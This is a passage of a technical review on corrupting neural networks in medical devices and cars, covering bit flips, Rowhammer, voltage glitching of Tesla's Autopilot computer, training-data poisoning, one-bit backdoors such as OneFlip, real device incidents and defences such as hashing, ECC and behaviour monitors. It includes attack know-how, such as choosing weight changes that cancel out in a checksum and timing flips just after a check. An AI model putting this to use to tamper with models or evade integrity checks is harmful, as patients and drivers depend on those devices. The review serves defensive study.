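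A radiologist would quickly notice a tool that flagged every scan or none, but a partial failure is harder to see. If corruption raises a tool's miss rate for haemorrhages from 10% to 30%, it would miss six out of 20 instead of two. A hospital with two haemorrhages a week would take ten weeks to see 20. The attack could be much faster. When Lin and colleagues flipped bits in GPU memory whose weak cells they had already located, 50 attempts took about half an hour per model.

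**Wearable monitors.** A doctor often sees only the recordings that a heart monitor flags, so if its network stops detecting an abnormal rhythm, the patient appears healthy. *ECGadv* (2019), a study of manipulated heart recordings, notes that a patient whose abnormal rhythm is labelled normal may miss the best period for treatment. If a seizure detector failed in a similar way, it would not alert the patient's carer.

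A high confidence score does not show that a network's diagnosis is correct. In an example from *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), researchers altered two recordings so slightly that an expert clinician could not tell, and the network gave the wrong diagnosis with 100% confidence. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) reports an attack that used off-the-shelf hardware to fool an arrhythmia detector. Corrupted weights, by contrast, would leave the recording intact, so a cardiologist could still find the abnormal rhythm in it, but only if the device stored the recording and somebody had a reason to look.

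Neural networks that analyze heart rhythms can fit in under 200 kB and run on a Cortex-M4, a common low-power processor. *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures* reports successful attacks on such a processor by disturbing its clock signal, though the networks attacked classified digits and everyday pictures rather than heart rhythms. The attack targeted the calculation of the final output and did not change the weights.

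### Poisoned training data

Researchers have studied attacks on medical AI during training much more thoroughly. In data poisoning, an attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the network learns a false association, such as treating tumours in one group of patients as harmless. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough for an attack, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. The absolute number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion, and the paper's opening example has only 250 bad images in a million. Its eight hospital scenarios are hypothetical, and the detection times, commonly 6 to 12 months, are estimates.

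These figures don't apply to a model that someone alters after approval. Abtahi and colleagues assume an insider who contributes data as part of their job and cannot change the deployed system, whereas someone who tampers with weights needs access to the device but not to the training data. The finding that 250 images are enough to poison a network therefore can't be used to estimate how many bits an attacker would have to flip.

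A poisoned model goes through the manufacturer's tests and the regulator's review, either of which may find the fault. If neither does, the manufacturer signs the model, secure boot accepts it, and every customer receives it. If an attacker instead alters the model after testing, the test results describe a network that is no longer in the device.

Comparing the weights in a device with the approved copy reveals tampering immediately, but it can't reveal poisoning, because the approved copy is also poisoned. Investigators can look for poisoning in the results of thousands of patients across many hospitals, whereas tampering with one insulin pump affects only one patient's results.

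An attacker can combine the two attacks by poisoning their own network and installing it in place of the approved model file. Research on how poisoned networks behave then applies, but estimates of how easily an attacker can get bad data into a manufacturer's training set do not.

### What a convincing experiment would include

A convincing experiment would use a network from a real product, or a close copy, in the same number format and on the same processor. The researchers would change the stored weights and leave them changed until the device would normally reload them. They would compare random bit flips with chosen ones, and show that an attacker could produce the chosen flips in that product's memory. They would also run the undamaged network under identical conditions, including any trigger. *Hammering the Diagnosis* lacks this last comparison.

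Tests should run with the device's dose limits, alarms and fallbacks on, then again with them off to show how much they help. Researchers should measure effects on patients, such as hours of dangerously low blood sugar for an insulin system or missed episodes for a heart monitor, rather than accuracy. A triage test should involve radiologists at work and measure both the added delay and how long they take to suspect the tool. Tests also need a varied set of patients. Hazard rates ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% across virtual patients, so a test on only two or three could have produced almost any rate in that range. Real patients vary further because they eat, exercise and fall ill.

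Insulin dosing is the most practical place to start because the networks are so small. If AIDANET's network takes up 11 kilobytes, it has about 90,000 bits, and testing every single-bit flip on ten virtual patients would take 900,000 simulated nights. At one second per night, a single processor core would finish in under 11 days, compared with 5,500 years to test every double flip in openpilot. Researchers would then know the worst single flip for those patients and conditions without relying on a search method to find it.

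## What has been found in devices and vehicles in use

Researchers deliberately introduced the errors in the tests described so far. Cases from products in use can show how often errors arise on their own and how far outsiders have got into the computers that hold the models. None of the cases below involves altered weights in a car or medical device in use, but in one, two wrong bits contributed to a patient's death.

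### Memory faults in large fleets

The best measurements of memory faults come from data centres, where there is enough memory to count rare failures. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in a correction to their paper *A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*, give fault rates for server memory chips from two vendors. A fault here means one underlying defect or disturbance, which may cause a single wrong reading or thousands.

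| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| All faults, in FIT per chip | 72 | 96 |
| Share that affect a single bit | 77% | 77% |
| Share that are probably transient | 39% | 28% |
| Share that are intermittent or potentially permanent | 61% | 72% |
| Faults that common ECC cannot correct, in FIT per chip | 17 | 23 |

The common form of ECC therefore can't correct about 24% of faults from either vendor. The original paper overstated the share of multi-bit faults because a bug in the analysis counted some single-bit faults as two-bit.

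A stronger code called chipkill corrects any fault confined to one memory chip, even if the whole chip fails. It spreads each word across many chips, 18 per module in the DDR4 servers. A phone or driving computer usually has only a few memory chips, so chipkill is mostly an option for hospital servers.

If a driving computer has four memory chips with vendor A's fault rate, a million such cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have about 115 memory faults a year, and common ECC could not correct about 27 of them. The 5.8 million convolution weights in the openpilot version that Schmedding and colleagues tested take up 23 MB, or about 0.6% of a 4 GB memory. If each fault affected one small area, fewer than one fault a year across the fleet would hit these weights, compared with nearly 60 for a model that filled half the memory.

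These estimates are rough and could be too high or too low, because servers run day and night in cooled rooms, while cars use a different type of memory, get very hot and cold, and are parked most of the time. They also leave out faults in the part of the memory that holds the program code, which can be just as harmful.

The high share of recurring faults limits how much a restart helps. A restart clears a transient error, but after an intermittent or permanent fault the bad memory cell remains and may corrupt the new copy of the weights or whatever else the software stores there.

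### Graphics cards and phones

Hospital imaging servers often use data-centre GPUs, for which reported error rates vary widely. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites a two-year Huawei study of 15,000 AI accelerators that found an average of 35 errors per device per month in their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This average probably doesn't describe a typical device, because one permanent fault can cause repeated errors. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) found that the average number of memory errors in servers was much larger than the median.

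Uncorrectable errors are far rarer. *RangeGuard* also cites Meta's training of a large language model on 16,384 GPUs, where memory errors of this kind interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days, or once per GPU every 34 years. In each case the hardware detected the error and the job stopped, which is much safer for a diagnostic tool than continuing with a wrong weight.

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs over 855 days and found that the memory went over 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. But they counted only memory errors that ECC could not correct, because the system did not log corrected errors. One memory error that the hardware failed to contain lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it and the GPU was not reset in time. If this can happen in a staffed computing centre,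 a hospital server could also run with a similar error for weeks.

Most phones and home computers have no ECC that covers the whole path to memory, and the best evidence about bit flips in them comes from browser crashes. A Firefox engineer who posts as gabrielesvelto reported that about 25,000 of 470,000 crash reports in one week, or 5%, showed signs of a bit flip. Some users then ran a short memory test, which found one hardware problem for every two suspected flips. The test checked at most 1 GiB for three seconds, so it probably missed other problems.

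We can't turn the 5% into a failure rate per phone because users choose whether to send reports, the reports do not identify the device, and a phone with bad memory crashes more often than a healthy one. The method also detects only errors that crash the browser. A bit flip that slightly changed an insulin dose would leave the dosing app running and produce no report. The data suggest that worn or defective memory is a more common problem than cosmic rays, which matches the server results.

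### Bit flips in implants

Implants have much less memory than servers, and much of it is a different type, so the record of memory errors in implants is a better guide than server data. Doctors and engineers have known about bit flips in implants for decades. Bradley and Normand (1998), in *Single event upsets in implantable cardioverter defibrillators*, found that the number of flips in implanted defibrillators matched what cosmic-ray neutrons should cause. Dong, Gwinn and colleagues (2016), in *Mitigating bit flips or single event upsets in epilepsy neurostimulators*, describe a case in a device that treats seizures. Porter, Wilkinson and colleagues (2008), in *Soft error reliability improvements for implantable medical devices*, warned that demand for more advanced functions had pushed manufacturers towards newer chips that are much more susceptible to such errors.

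The most serious case is a death in May 2017. In a letter to doctors, Boston Scientific (2017) wrote that radiation from the environment had corrupted one memory location in a patient's implanted defibrillator. The device then repeatedly delivered an unusual amount of energy, which stopped it from detecting and treating a dangerous heart rhythm. The company's engineers examined the returned device, then reproduced the behaviour by flipping two adjacent bits in similar devices. They found no other scenario that produced it. The explanation is convincing, although it is based on the manufacturer's own investigation.

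According to the letter, the chance of this particular corruption is one in 300,000 per device over five years. About 37,000 devices were in distribution worldwide. Even if all of them had been in use for five years, the expected number of events would be 0.12. Either the patient was very unlucky or the estimate is too low, and one event is not enough to tell which.

Boston Scientific told doctors that extra check-ups would not help, because nobody could detect this type of memory corruption. The affected memory normally changes while the device runs, so the software had no fixed value to compare it with. Corruption is easier to detect in a trained network's weights, because they stay the same and the device can compare them with a stored checksum. The company planned an update that would prevent the unusual energy delivery whichever bits were wrong. The dose monitors and pacing limits that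 researchers have tested in simulation work similarly.

Radiotherapy exposes implants to far more radiation than everyday life does. *Influence of radiotherapy on cardiac implantable devices and leads* reports two device resets in 54 courses of treatment, both in courses that used radiation that produces neutrons. Plettenberg (2025) measured the effect of neutrons and protons on memory chips, pacemakers and defibrillators, and writes that nobody had yet sufficiently quantified this effect for implants.

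*Pacemaker Malfunction Triggered by Cybersecurity Activation During Carbon Ion Radiotherapy* (Horigome, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a security feature activated in an 83-year-old man's pacemaker during his cancer treatment. The pacemaker blocked all external communication and switched to a backup mode, as it would after detecting an unauthorised signal. The doctors presumed that neutrons had disturbed its circuits. The pacemaker kept his heart beating at about 60 beats a minute, but several alerts were off and only the manufacturer could unlock it. His doctors cancelled the last of four radiation sessions.

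The backup mode worked, since the man had no symptoms. The case also shows that it can be hard to tell a random fault from an attack. If the device log had recorded only "security lock activated", investigators would have been led to suspect a hacker.

### Tesla's driving computer

The abstract of the Chaos Computer Club talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* describes the most relevant security research on a production car. The researchers used voltage glitching to gain root access to the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot, which gave them full control of its operating system. They wanted to recover camera recordings and sensor data that could help crash investigators.

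The attack required physical access to the circuit board. The tools cost 600 euros, according to Notebookcheck, so specialised knowledge was the bigger obstacle. According to a passage quoted in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*, the team could extract any code and user data, along with a hardware-unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers.

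The abstract lists the machine-learning models among the things Autopilot's security protects from competitors. Someone with root access could probably read them, and many of the attacks described earlier require a copy of the weights. The team does not claim to have changed any weights or tested how an altered model would drive. A later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, *Glitching AP4*, examined a newer Autopilot computer. The talk's system diagram shows the computer's connection to steering and braking, so an altered model there could in principle affect both.

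How long such a change would last depends on the start-up checks. In an earlier 2023 attack, the same team glitched Tesla's entertainment computer to run modified firmware. VicOne's *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Features via Firmware Patching and Voltage Glitching* notes that an attacker would have to repeat the glitch at every restart, although settings can be changed without modifying the firmware. If the driving computer also checks its model at each start, an attacker who altered the model file would need to leave glitching equipment in the car or find another way past the check. An attacker who only wanted to copy the weights would need to succeed only once.

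### Medical devices that accept unverified files

Security researchers have found easier ways into medical devices than injecting faults into a chip. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a backdoor in a monitor that displays patients' vital signs. All three firmware versions CISA examined contained a function that connects to a fixed internet address, then downloads and runs files. The address belonged to a university with no connection to the manufacturer. CISA considered the function very unlikely to be a normal update mechanism because it did not check the files' integrity or track versions.

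Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, have had similar problems. MedTech Dive reports that the US government gave the highest possible severity score to a weakness in the BD Alaris Gateway Workstation, a docking station for these pumps. CISA's *Smiths Medical Medfusion 4000 Wireless Syringe Infusion Pump Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2017) lists eight weaknesses. CISA's *Baxter Sigma Spectrum Infusion Pump (Update A)* (2022) describes a critical function that anyone could use without logging in. Another CISA advisory covers the Wi-Fi module of a B. Braun pump.

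| Product | Access an attacker would need | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Contec CMS8000 | Control of the fixed internet address | Run their own files on the monitor |
| BD Alaris Gateway | The hospital network | Upload files, change the infusion rate or stop the device |
| Smiths Medfusion 4000 | The pump's network connection | Possibly take over the module that controls treatment |
| Baxter Spectrum | The pump's network connection | Change the pump's configuration |
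| B. Braun pump | The hospital's device Wi-Fi and a password | Control the communication module |

The advisories show that some manufacturers left out the signature check that would also protect a model file. If a device runs any file it receives, an attacker can replace the dosing program, the limits on its output and any neural network on the device at the same time. The advisories don't mention neural networks, so these are not cases of weight tampering.

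Access to a pump's communications does not always give an attacker control of the drug. The Smiths pump has separate modules for communication and treatment, but according to RAPS (2017), a professional body for regulatory specialists, the government warned that an attacker might compromise both. The manufacturer called an attack in a clinic "highly unlikely" and later released a patch. BD had received no reports of anyone exploiting the Alaris weakness, but hospitals would find it hard to notice such an attack if it only made the pump run a little too fast.

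### The Toyota dispute

Drivers have also blamed electronics for accidents, most famously in Toyota cars that accelerated unintentionally. In 2013, an expert witness for the plaintiffs in Bookout v. Toyota testified that a single bit flip could cause unintended acceleration. The 2005 Camry's engine computer ran 24 tasks, small programs that were all supposed to keep running. The operating system kept a list of them in memory, and one wrong bit in that list could stop a task.

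If the task that controlled the throttle stopped, the throttle could stay open. The witness's material included an example in which a car passed 90 mph during 30 seconds of unintended acceleration without any safety mechanism intervening. The throttle control did not use a neural network, so this kind of failure is closer to the attacks on compiled code described earlier, where changing one bit outside the weights was enough to ruin the whole computation.

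The US government had reached a different conclusion in February 2011, when the Department of Transportation announced that NASA engineers had found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. The engineers had examined the circuits and more than 280,000 lines of software. The only known causes were sticking accelerator pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedal, for which Toyota had recalled nearly eight million vehicles. An appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* includes bit flips caused by radiation among the possible failures it considered.

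The department's wording was stronger than the investigation could support. Koopman (2014), a software safety researcher who testified for the plaintiffs, emphasises that NASA had a tight deadline and limited information, and that failing to find a "smoking gun" did not clear the system. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that the government had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to see how the investigators reached their conclusions. NASA could not have addressed the 2013 testimony in its report, which came out more than two years earlier.

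The testimony showed only that a bit flip could cause such an accident, and nobody has shown that one did. In the defibrillator case, engineers matched the behaviour of a returned device to a specific pair of bits, but there is no comparable record of a wrong bit in the memory of a crashed Toyota.

Boston Scientific's estimate gives a very rough idea of how often this might happen. Suppose a critical location in the engine computer is as likely to flip per hour of use as the one in the defibrillator, and each car runs for 400 hours a year. Eight million cars would then have a combined total of about one such flip in five years. This could explain a few accidents at most, unless the software had many critical bits. The hardware is different, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but the pedals and floor mats remain the better explanation for most cases.

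### Why the lack of known attacks is weak evidence

Journalists report that attackers have not been caught using these methods. In *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, Johnivan (2025) wrote in August that nobody had yet seen OneFlip, the one-bit backdoor attack, in the wild. He quotes the OneFlip paper's conclusion that "the practical risk remains low", but adds that the researchers have released code that automates the attack. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, written after the new attacks of spring 2026, Sims likewise reported that nobody had yet seen Rowhammer used in the wild. His article predates GPUThor, the attack that defeated ECC on one graphics card.

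How reassuring this is depends on how likely anyone would be to notice. If n attacks have taken place, and each had a probability d of someone recognising and reporting it, the chance that the public would know of none is

(1 − d)^n

If half of all attacks became public, five attacks would have about a 3% chance of all staying unknown. If only one in a hundred did, 69 attacks would have about a 50% chance of all staying unknown. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence against a wave of attacks that visibly crash cars or stop pumps, but weak evidence against a few quiet attacks on chosen victims.

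The chance of detecting weight tampering in memory is probably low, because a restart erases the evidence and few products record whether their weights are intact. Even the data-centre system that Cui and colleagues studied did not log corrected errors, although these could be the first sign of a Rowhammer attempt.

Surviving evidence may not reach investigators. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), quoting the Washington Post, describes a lawsuit in which Tesla said it could not find the data from a crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers gave a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents to an independent hacker, who within minutes found key data that had been marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the data moments after the crash. Most crash victims do not have a forensic copy of the computer or someone who can read it. Such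 data can show what the car did, but finding a wrong weight would also require a copy of the working memory made before the power went off.

Attackers may also have had little reason to tamper with weights or inject faults. Someone who can reach an infusion pump over the hospital network can change the infusion rate directly, and a thief who wants to copy a company's model gains nothing by damaging it. Attacks on memory will become more attractive as manufacturers block easier attacks, so the lack of known attacks so far is a poor basis for predicting whether a car will be attacked in the next ten years.

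## How well protections hold up in tests

A device can protect its model by checking that the stored weights are unchanged, correcting wrong bits, limiting the harm a wrong bit does, or monitoring the network's behaviour for signs of damage. Researchers have tested methods of each kind, mostly in software and mostly against attacks the designers had anticipated.

### Checking the stored weights

The simplest check is a checksum, a short number computed from all the weights. The device stores this number, then recomputes it later and compares the two. Suppose three 8-bit weights are 12, −5 and 40, and the checksum is their sum, 47. If a particle strike flips the top bit of 40, that weight becomes −88 and the sum becomes −81, which no longer matches the stored 47. Real devices use better formulas, such as the common CRC-32, which catches every single-bit error and misses only about one in 4.3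 billion random corruptions.

An attacker can choose changes that cancel out. Adding 10 to the first weight and subtracting 10 from the second leaves the sum at 47. A cryptographic hash prevents this, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights with the same hash. But an attacker who can also write to where the device stores the hash can replace it with the hash of the altered weights, and the comparison then succeeds.

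A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can produce a matching value for altered weights. The maker can instead sign the hash of the approved model, so the device doesn't need a secret key. Neither method helps if the attacker controls the program that performs the check, because they can skip it. The check should therefore run in a separate security chip or a protected part of the processor.

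A plain checksum is more useful against Rowhammer than against an attacker with full control, because Rowhammer flips only bits in weak memory cells. To make a stored 32-bit checksum match the altered weights, a Rowhammer attacker would have to flip about 16 particular bits of one word, which is practically impossible. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes a similar check for the intermediate results that language-model servers keep for reuse. The server hashes each block when it stores it and again at every use, and if the hashes differ, it discards the block and recomputes it. According to the paper, the hash needs no cryptographic strength because bit flips change only a few bits. That is right for random faults, but an attacker with many flips to choose from could search in advance for a combination that leaves a weak hash unchanged.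 The server also needs clean weights to recompute the block, and a device with a corrupted model doesn't have them in its working memory.

Authenticated memory checks weights in hardware. The memory controller stores a keyed tag with every block it writes and verifies the tag whenever it reads the block, so it detects changed weights when the accelerator loads them. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory use, and reading the tags takes up memory bandwidth.

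Several research methods save time by checking only the parameters an attacker is likely to choose. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) summarises a number of them. HASHTAG hashes only the most vulnerable layers. NeuroPots plants decoy neurons that attract an attacker's search, checks those, and restores altered weights from a clean copy in a protected part of the processor. It reportedly achieves a mitigation rate of 93.3%, while increasing running time by 9.7% and reducing accuracy by about one percentage point.

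The saving depends on correctly guessing what the attacker will change. Abumandour and colleagues note that most such defences cover only the weights, while CoarseHammer targets the biases and other high-precision parameters. They did not test CoarseHammer against HASHTAG or NeuroPots, but a check can't detect a change in data it never reads. Covering the biases would add little overhead because they make up so few of the parameter bits. A complete check should also include the quantisation step sizes and the program code.

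Even a hash check of the entire memory would miss the laser attack on flash, because the stored weights stay correct. The hash would differ only if the attacker also fired the laser while the device was computing it.

### How long a check takes

Suppose a driving computer has a 50 MB model and can hash 1 GB per second. A full check takes

50 MB ÷ 1,000 MB/s = 0.05 s = 50 ms

At 20 camera frames a second, a new frame arrives every 50 ms, which is also how long it takes to hash the whole model. Hashing the model for every frame would therefore keep the hashing processor fully occupied. The device can instead hash one slice per frame until it has covered the whole model, but then a bit flip that occurs just after the device checks the affected slice goes undetected until the next pass.

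| Slice hashed per frame | Time per frame | Share of frame interval | Longest wait for detection | Distance travelled at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 1 ms | 2% | 2.5 s | 39 m |
| 5 MB | 5 ms | 10% | 0.5 s | 8 m |
| 10 MB | 10 ms | 20% | 0.25 s | 4 m |
| 50 MB | 50 ms | 100% | 0.05 s | 0.8 m |

The share of processing time spent on hashing, multiplied by the longest detection delay, is always 50 ms, the time one full hash takes. Halving that share therefore doubles the longest delay. A random fault goes undetected for half the longest delay on average, but an attacker who can time the bit flip to just after a check gets the full delay.

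In the withdrawn STAFI simulations, faults meant to steer the car right caused a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average. To check all the weights within that time, the device would have to spend about 4% of each frame interval on hashing, and more if it also needs time to react. Checking the weights in 1 MB slices would often be too slow. Dedicated hashing hardware could speed up all of these checks, but reading the weights would still take memory bandwidth from the accelerator.

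An insulin controller can check its weights much more easily. If it doses every five minutes, it could hash even the 50 MB model before each dose, since the 50 ms this takes is one six-thousandth of the cycle. Hashing an 11 kB network like AIDANET's would take 11 ms on a chip a thousand times slower. The controller can therefore detect a corrupted weight before using it, unless a bit flips between the check and the calculation.

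### Correcting wrong bits

A hash can detect a change in stored data but cannot recover the original, so repair needs an error-correcting code (ECC). The GPUThor attack showed that ordinary ECC can fail. Stronger codes need more check bits, so researchers have looked for ways to store these bits without extra memory.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, hide the check bits in the weights themselves. Their method uses the fact that some layers are far more sensitive than others, and high-order bits matter more than low-order ones. It works in three steps:

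1. It flips bits in one layer at a time, measures the loss of accuracy and ranks the layers.
2. In the most sensitive layers it computes check bits for the high-order bits of each group of weights. One version takes the top four bits of 12 weights, 48 bits in all, and adds 88 check bits, enough to correct 12 errors.
3. It writes the check bits into the low-order bits of the less sensitive layers, where they barely affect the output.

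Because the check bits outnumber the bits they protect, at most about 48% of the weights can have this protection before the check bits take up space in the protected layers.

A secret key determines how the method hides the check bits and which weights share a group. Rahaman and colleagues used Rakin and colleagues' bit search to choose and flip 500 bits in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They protected 10% of the weights with a lighter code that corrects four errors per group. When neighbouring weights shared a group, the flips put as many as 14 errors in one group, 22 groups failed, and accuracy fell to 10.1%, the same as with no protection. When the key scattered the weights across groups, the same flips put at most three errors in any group, and accuracy stayed at 94.9%.

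The method failed on ResNet-18 with ImageNet. The error-correcting code repaired the 10% of weights it protected, but bit flips also hit the other 90%, and accuracy was only 1.5%. With neighbouring weights grouped together, even the stronger code left compact networks at 64% and 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This matters for embedded products, which often use such networks.

SANAI's main result is for random errors. According to the abstract, accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal when up to 12% of bits are wrong, but the detailed results vary more. At 12%, ResNet-18 on ImageNet loses less than half a point, while the vision transformer ViT-B/16 loses 7.7 points and EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-100 loses 9.6. These tests assume that errors hit only the protected layers and leave the hidden check bits intact. With errors everywhere, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 89.3% instead of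 93.1%, compared with 10.8% without protection.

An error rate of 12%, or about 11 million wrong bits in ResNet-18, is far higher than Rowhammer has produced. In the most vulnerable of the 40 DDR4 modules that Abumandour and colleagues cite, about 0.2% of bits could be flipped. Such high error rates are relevant to chips that save power by running their memory at too low a voltage, but the test with 500 chosen flips is more informative about security.

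Rahaman and colleagues designed a checker that reads the weights on their way to the accelerator. In synthesis, which estimates a chip's size and speed before it is built, the checker added 0.41% to the accelerator's area and caused no delay. It detects every single-bit flip but leaves correction to separate software, so the 0.41% covers only detection. It also uses a weaker code than the accuracy tests did. A version that corrected errors in hardware needed a buffer as large as the whole weight file. When blocks had more errors than the code could correct, it changed 44% to 47% of them to wrong values without flagging an error.

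The attacker in these tests may know the weights and the code but not the key. On a small language model, an attacker who knew a fixed grouping needed about 600 errors to do the damage that 26 flips did without protection. When the grouping was secret, 1,300 errors did no lasting damage, but an attacker with the key could overload the groups again. If a manufacturer used one key for every car, someone who extracted it from a scrapped unit could use it against the whole fleet. Separate keys would avoid this, but each device would need its own model file, because the hidden check bits depend on the key.

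### Limiting the damage

Range restriction leaves wrong weights in place but limits their effect. Before release, the developer records the largest value that each layer normally produces, and software on the device replaces anything larger with that maximum. If a layer's outputs normally lie between 0 and 6 and a corrupted floating-point weight produces 10³⁰, the next layer receives 6. This adds little overhead and prevents one enormous number from dominating later calculations.

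Range restriction does much less for a quantised network, whose layers already cut off their outputs at the limits of the 8-bit range. Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger, a range-restriction method, to their six image and speech networks and repeated the CoarseHammer attack with the same bit flips. The attack's success rate did not change on any of the networks. In 91% of the layers, Ranger's limits were the same as those of the 8-bit format.

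Stricter limits for each channel (a group of related outputs within a layer) also had little effect on five networks, where the attack still succeeded in 96.8% to 100% of runs. On ResNet50, they reduced its success rate from 89.8% to 66.5%. The weakness is inherent in the method, because a flip in a high-order bit of a bias pushes a channel to its maximum on every image, and the limit holds it there. The value is within the normal range but no longer depends on the image.

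Other researchers change the network's design, for example by storing each weight in a single bit so that no flip can make it large. Abumandour and colleagues cite a result in which a bit search needed 541 flips to ruin a ResNet-20 protected this way, up from 28. The biases remain in a wider format, however, because reducing them too would greatly lower accuracy. On networks with 4-bit and 6-bit weights, CoarseHammer still reduced accuracy to chance in at least 94.6% of runs.

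ObfusBFA, a defense by Yan and colleagues, moves the vulnerable bits by adding layers that pass their input on unchanged, neurons whose weights are all zero, and instructions that do nothing. The network gives the same answers, but its parameters and code end up at different places in memory each time the device loads them. An attacker who targets a location from an earlier copy then flips a more or less random bit, which usually does no harm.

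Yan and colleagues assume a strong attacker who runs a program on the same machine and knows the original weights, the training data and how ObfusBFA works, but not its random choices. Flipping ten chosen bits reduced an unprotected ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 0.1%, while the protected network lost no accuracy. ObfusBFA increased the running time of a ResNet-20 by 6.6%. Yan and colleagues suggest generating a new layout about every ten minutes, since finding and flipping bits with Rowhammer can take hours.

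They also tested an attacker who flips a range of bits around each target to make up for the shift. They report no significant drop in accuracy, but when the attacker used the narrowest range, ResNet-20 fell from 85.4% to 76.1% and ResNet-32 from 84.4% to 75.1%. Neither network's accuracy collapsed, but a loss of about nine points could matter in a product.

A shifting layout also complicates other checks, because a hash of the approved model no longer matches the copy in memory. The device has to compute a new reference hash each time the layout changes and protect it from the attacker.

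### Noticing wrong behaviour

A device can also run a second, smaller network and compare its answer with the main network's. In DeepDyve, one such method, the device reruns the main network if the answers differ. This works well for a passing fault, such as a single misread weight, because the rerun will probably be correct.

Rerunning a network doesn't correct errors caused by a wrong value that stays in memory. Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve with a checker network half the size of the main one. They used CoarseHammer to flip 20 bits in each network, assuming that an attacker who can find one network's biases can find the other's. DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs, which made the attack obvious. But rerunning the corrupted main network produced the same kind of wrong answer, so the device had no correct output to use. A checker in separate, better-protected memory could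 at least take over as a less accurate substitute.

Even without an attack, disagreements between the two networks caused false alarms on 9% of inputs. At 20 frames a second, that would be almost two false alarms a second. This rate is acceptable if the system responds to an alarm by running the main network again, but not if it hands control to the driver.

Performance monitors track activity inside the network instead. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with SANAI's, records statistics for each layer, such as the share of outputs that are zero and how widely the values spread. A small classifier compares these with statistics from an unaltered network to detect altered weights. The table shows how well it detected bit flips in different parts of a 32-bit weight.

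| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% |

Weak detection of flips in fraction bits is less serious because these flips rarely change the network's answers. The monitor's reported detection rate of 91.3% for single random flips is harder to explain, since 23 of the 32 bits are fraction bits and the rates in the table imply an average of at most about 81%. The random flips may have favoured exponent bits, or the two tests may have used different mixes of healthy and damaged networks.

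Rahaman and colleagues measured detection in software on a graphics card and estimated the hardware overhead from a separate chip design. Monitoring added about 10% to the running time, less than 3% to energy use and less than 4% to the chip's area. Using only 20 of the statistics reduced the added time to about 6%. The overhead stays the same however many bits the attacker flips, which is an advantage over codes that need more check bits for every extra error.

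False alarm rates were mostly between 3% and 4% in the tests with a few random bit flips. At 3%, a car that checks every camera frame would have 36 false alarms a minute, and an insulin controller would have about nine a day. If frames were independent, waiting for five alarms in a row would reduce the car's false alarms to about one every 600 hours and delay detection by only a quarter of a second. But consecutive frames look alike, so an unusual scene that causes one false alarm would probably cause several in a row.

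Behaviour monitors also have little to detect in a well-made backdoor. OneFlip, the one-bit backdoor attack, barely changes the network's behaviour until the trigger appears, and by then the network is already giving the attacker's answer. A hash would catch the flip the next time the weights were checked, whether or not the trigger had appeared. But a monitor can detect some faults that leave the stored weights correct, such as a disturbed calculation.

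### From an alarm to a safe state

BARE-AI also tries to repair the network by finding weights in each suspicious layer that lie unusually far from the layer's average and setting them to that average. On ImageNet, 15 flips reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, and the repair restored it to 67.4%.

The repair worked much less well against the sign-flip attack of Galil and colleagues. A hundred sign flips reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.1% to 29.3%, and the repair raised it only to 46.9%. Part of the reason is that flipping a weight w to −w creates an error of 2w, and because the average weight in a layer is usually close to zero, the repair only reduces that error to about w. Another table in the paper lists a "recovery" of 94.1% for what appears to be the same damaged network. That is higher than the network's accuracy before the attack, so the figure may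 measure something other than accuracy.

Reloading the correct weights is safer than estimating them. A car that keeps its signed model file in flash can load a new copy from there. At an assumed read speed of 500 MB per second, a 50 MB model takes 100 ms to load and another 50 ms to hash, so the car misses three frames. The new copy should go in a different part of memory, because a defective cell in the old location would corrupt it too, and a Rowhammer attacker may still be targeting that location.

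The device needs a safe fallback during the reload. A car can hold its course for a few frames, but if the reload fails, it needs a driver who is ready to take over or a second system that can stop it. An insulin pump can return to a pre-programmed rate, as some do when sensor readings stop. Switching off would be a poor choice for either, because a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long and a car at speed still has to steer.

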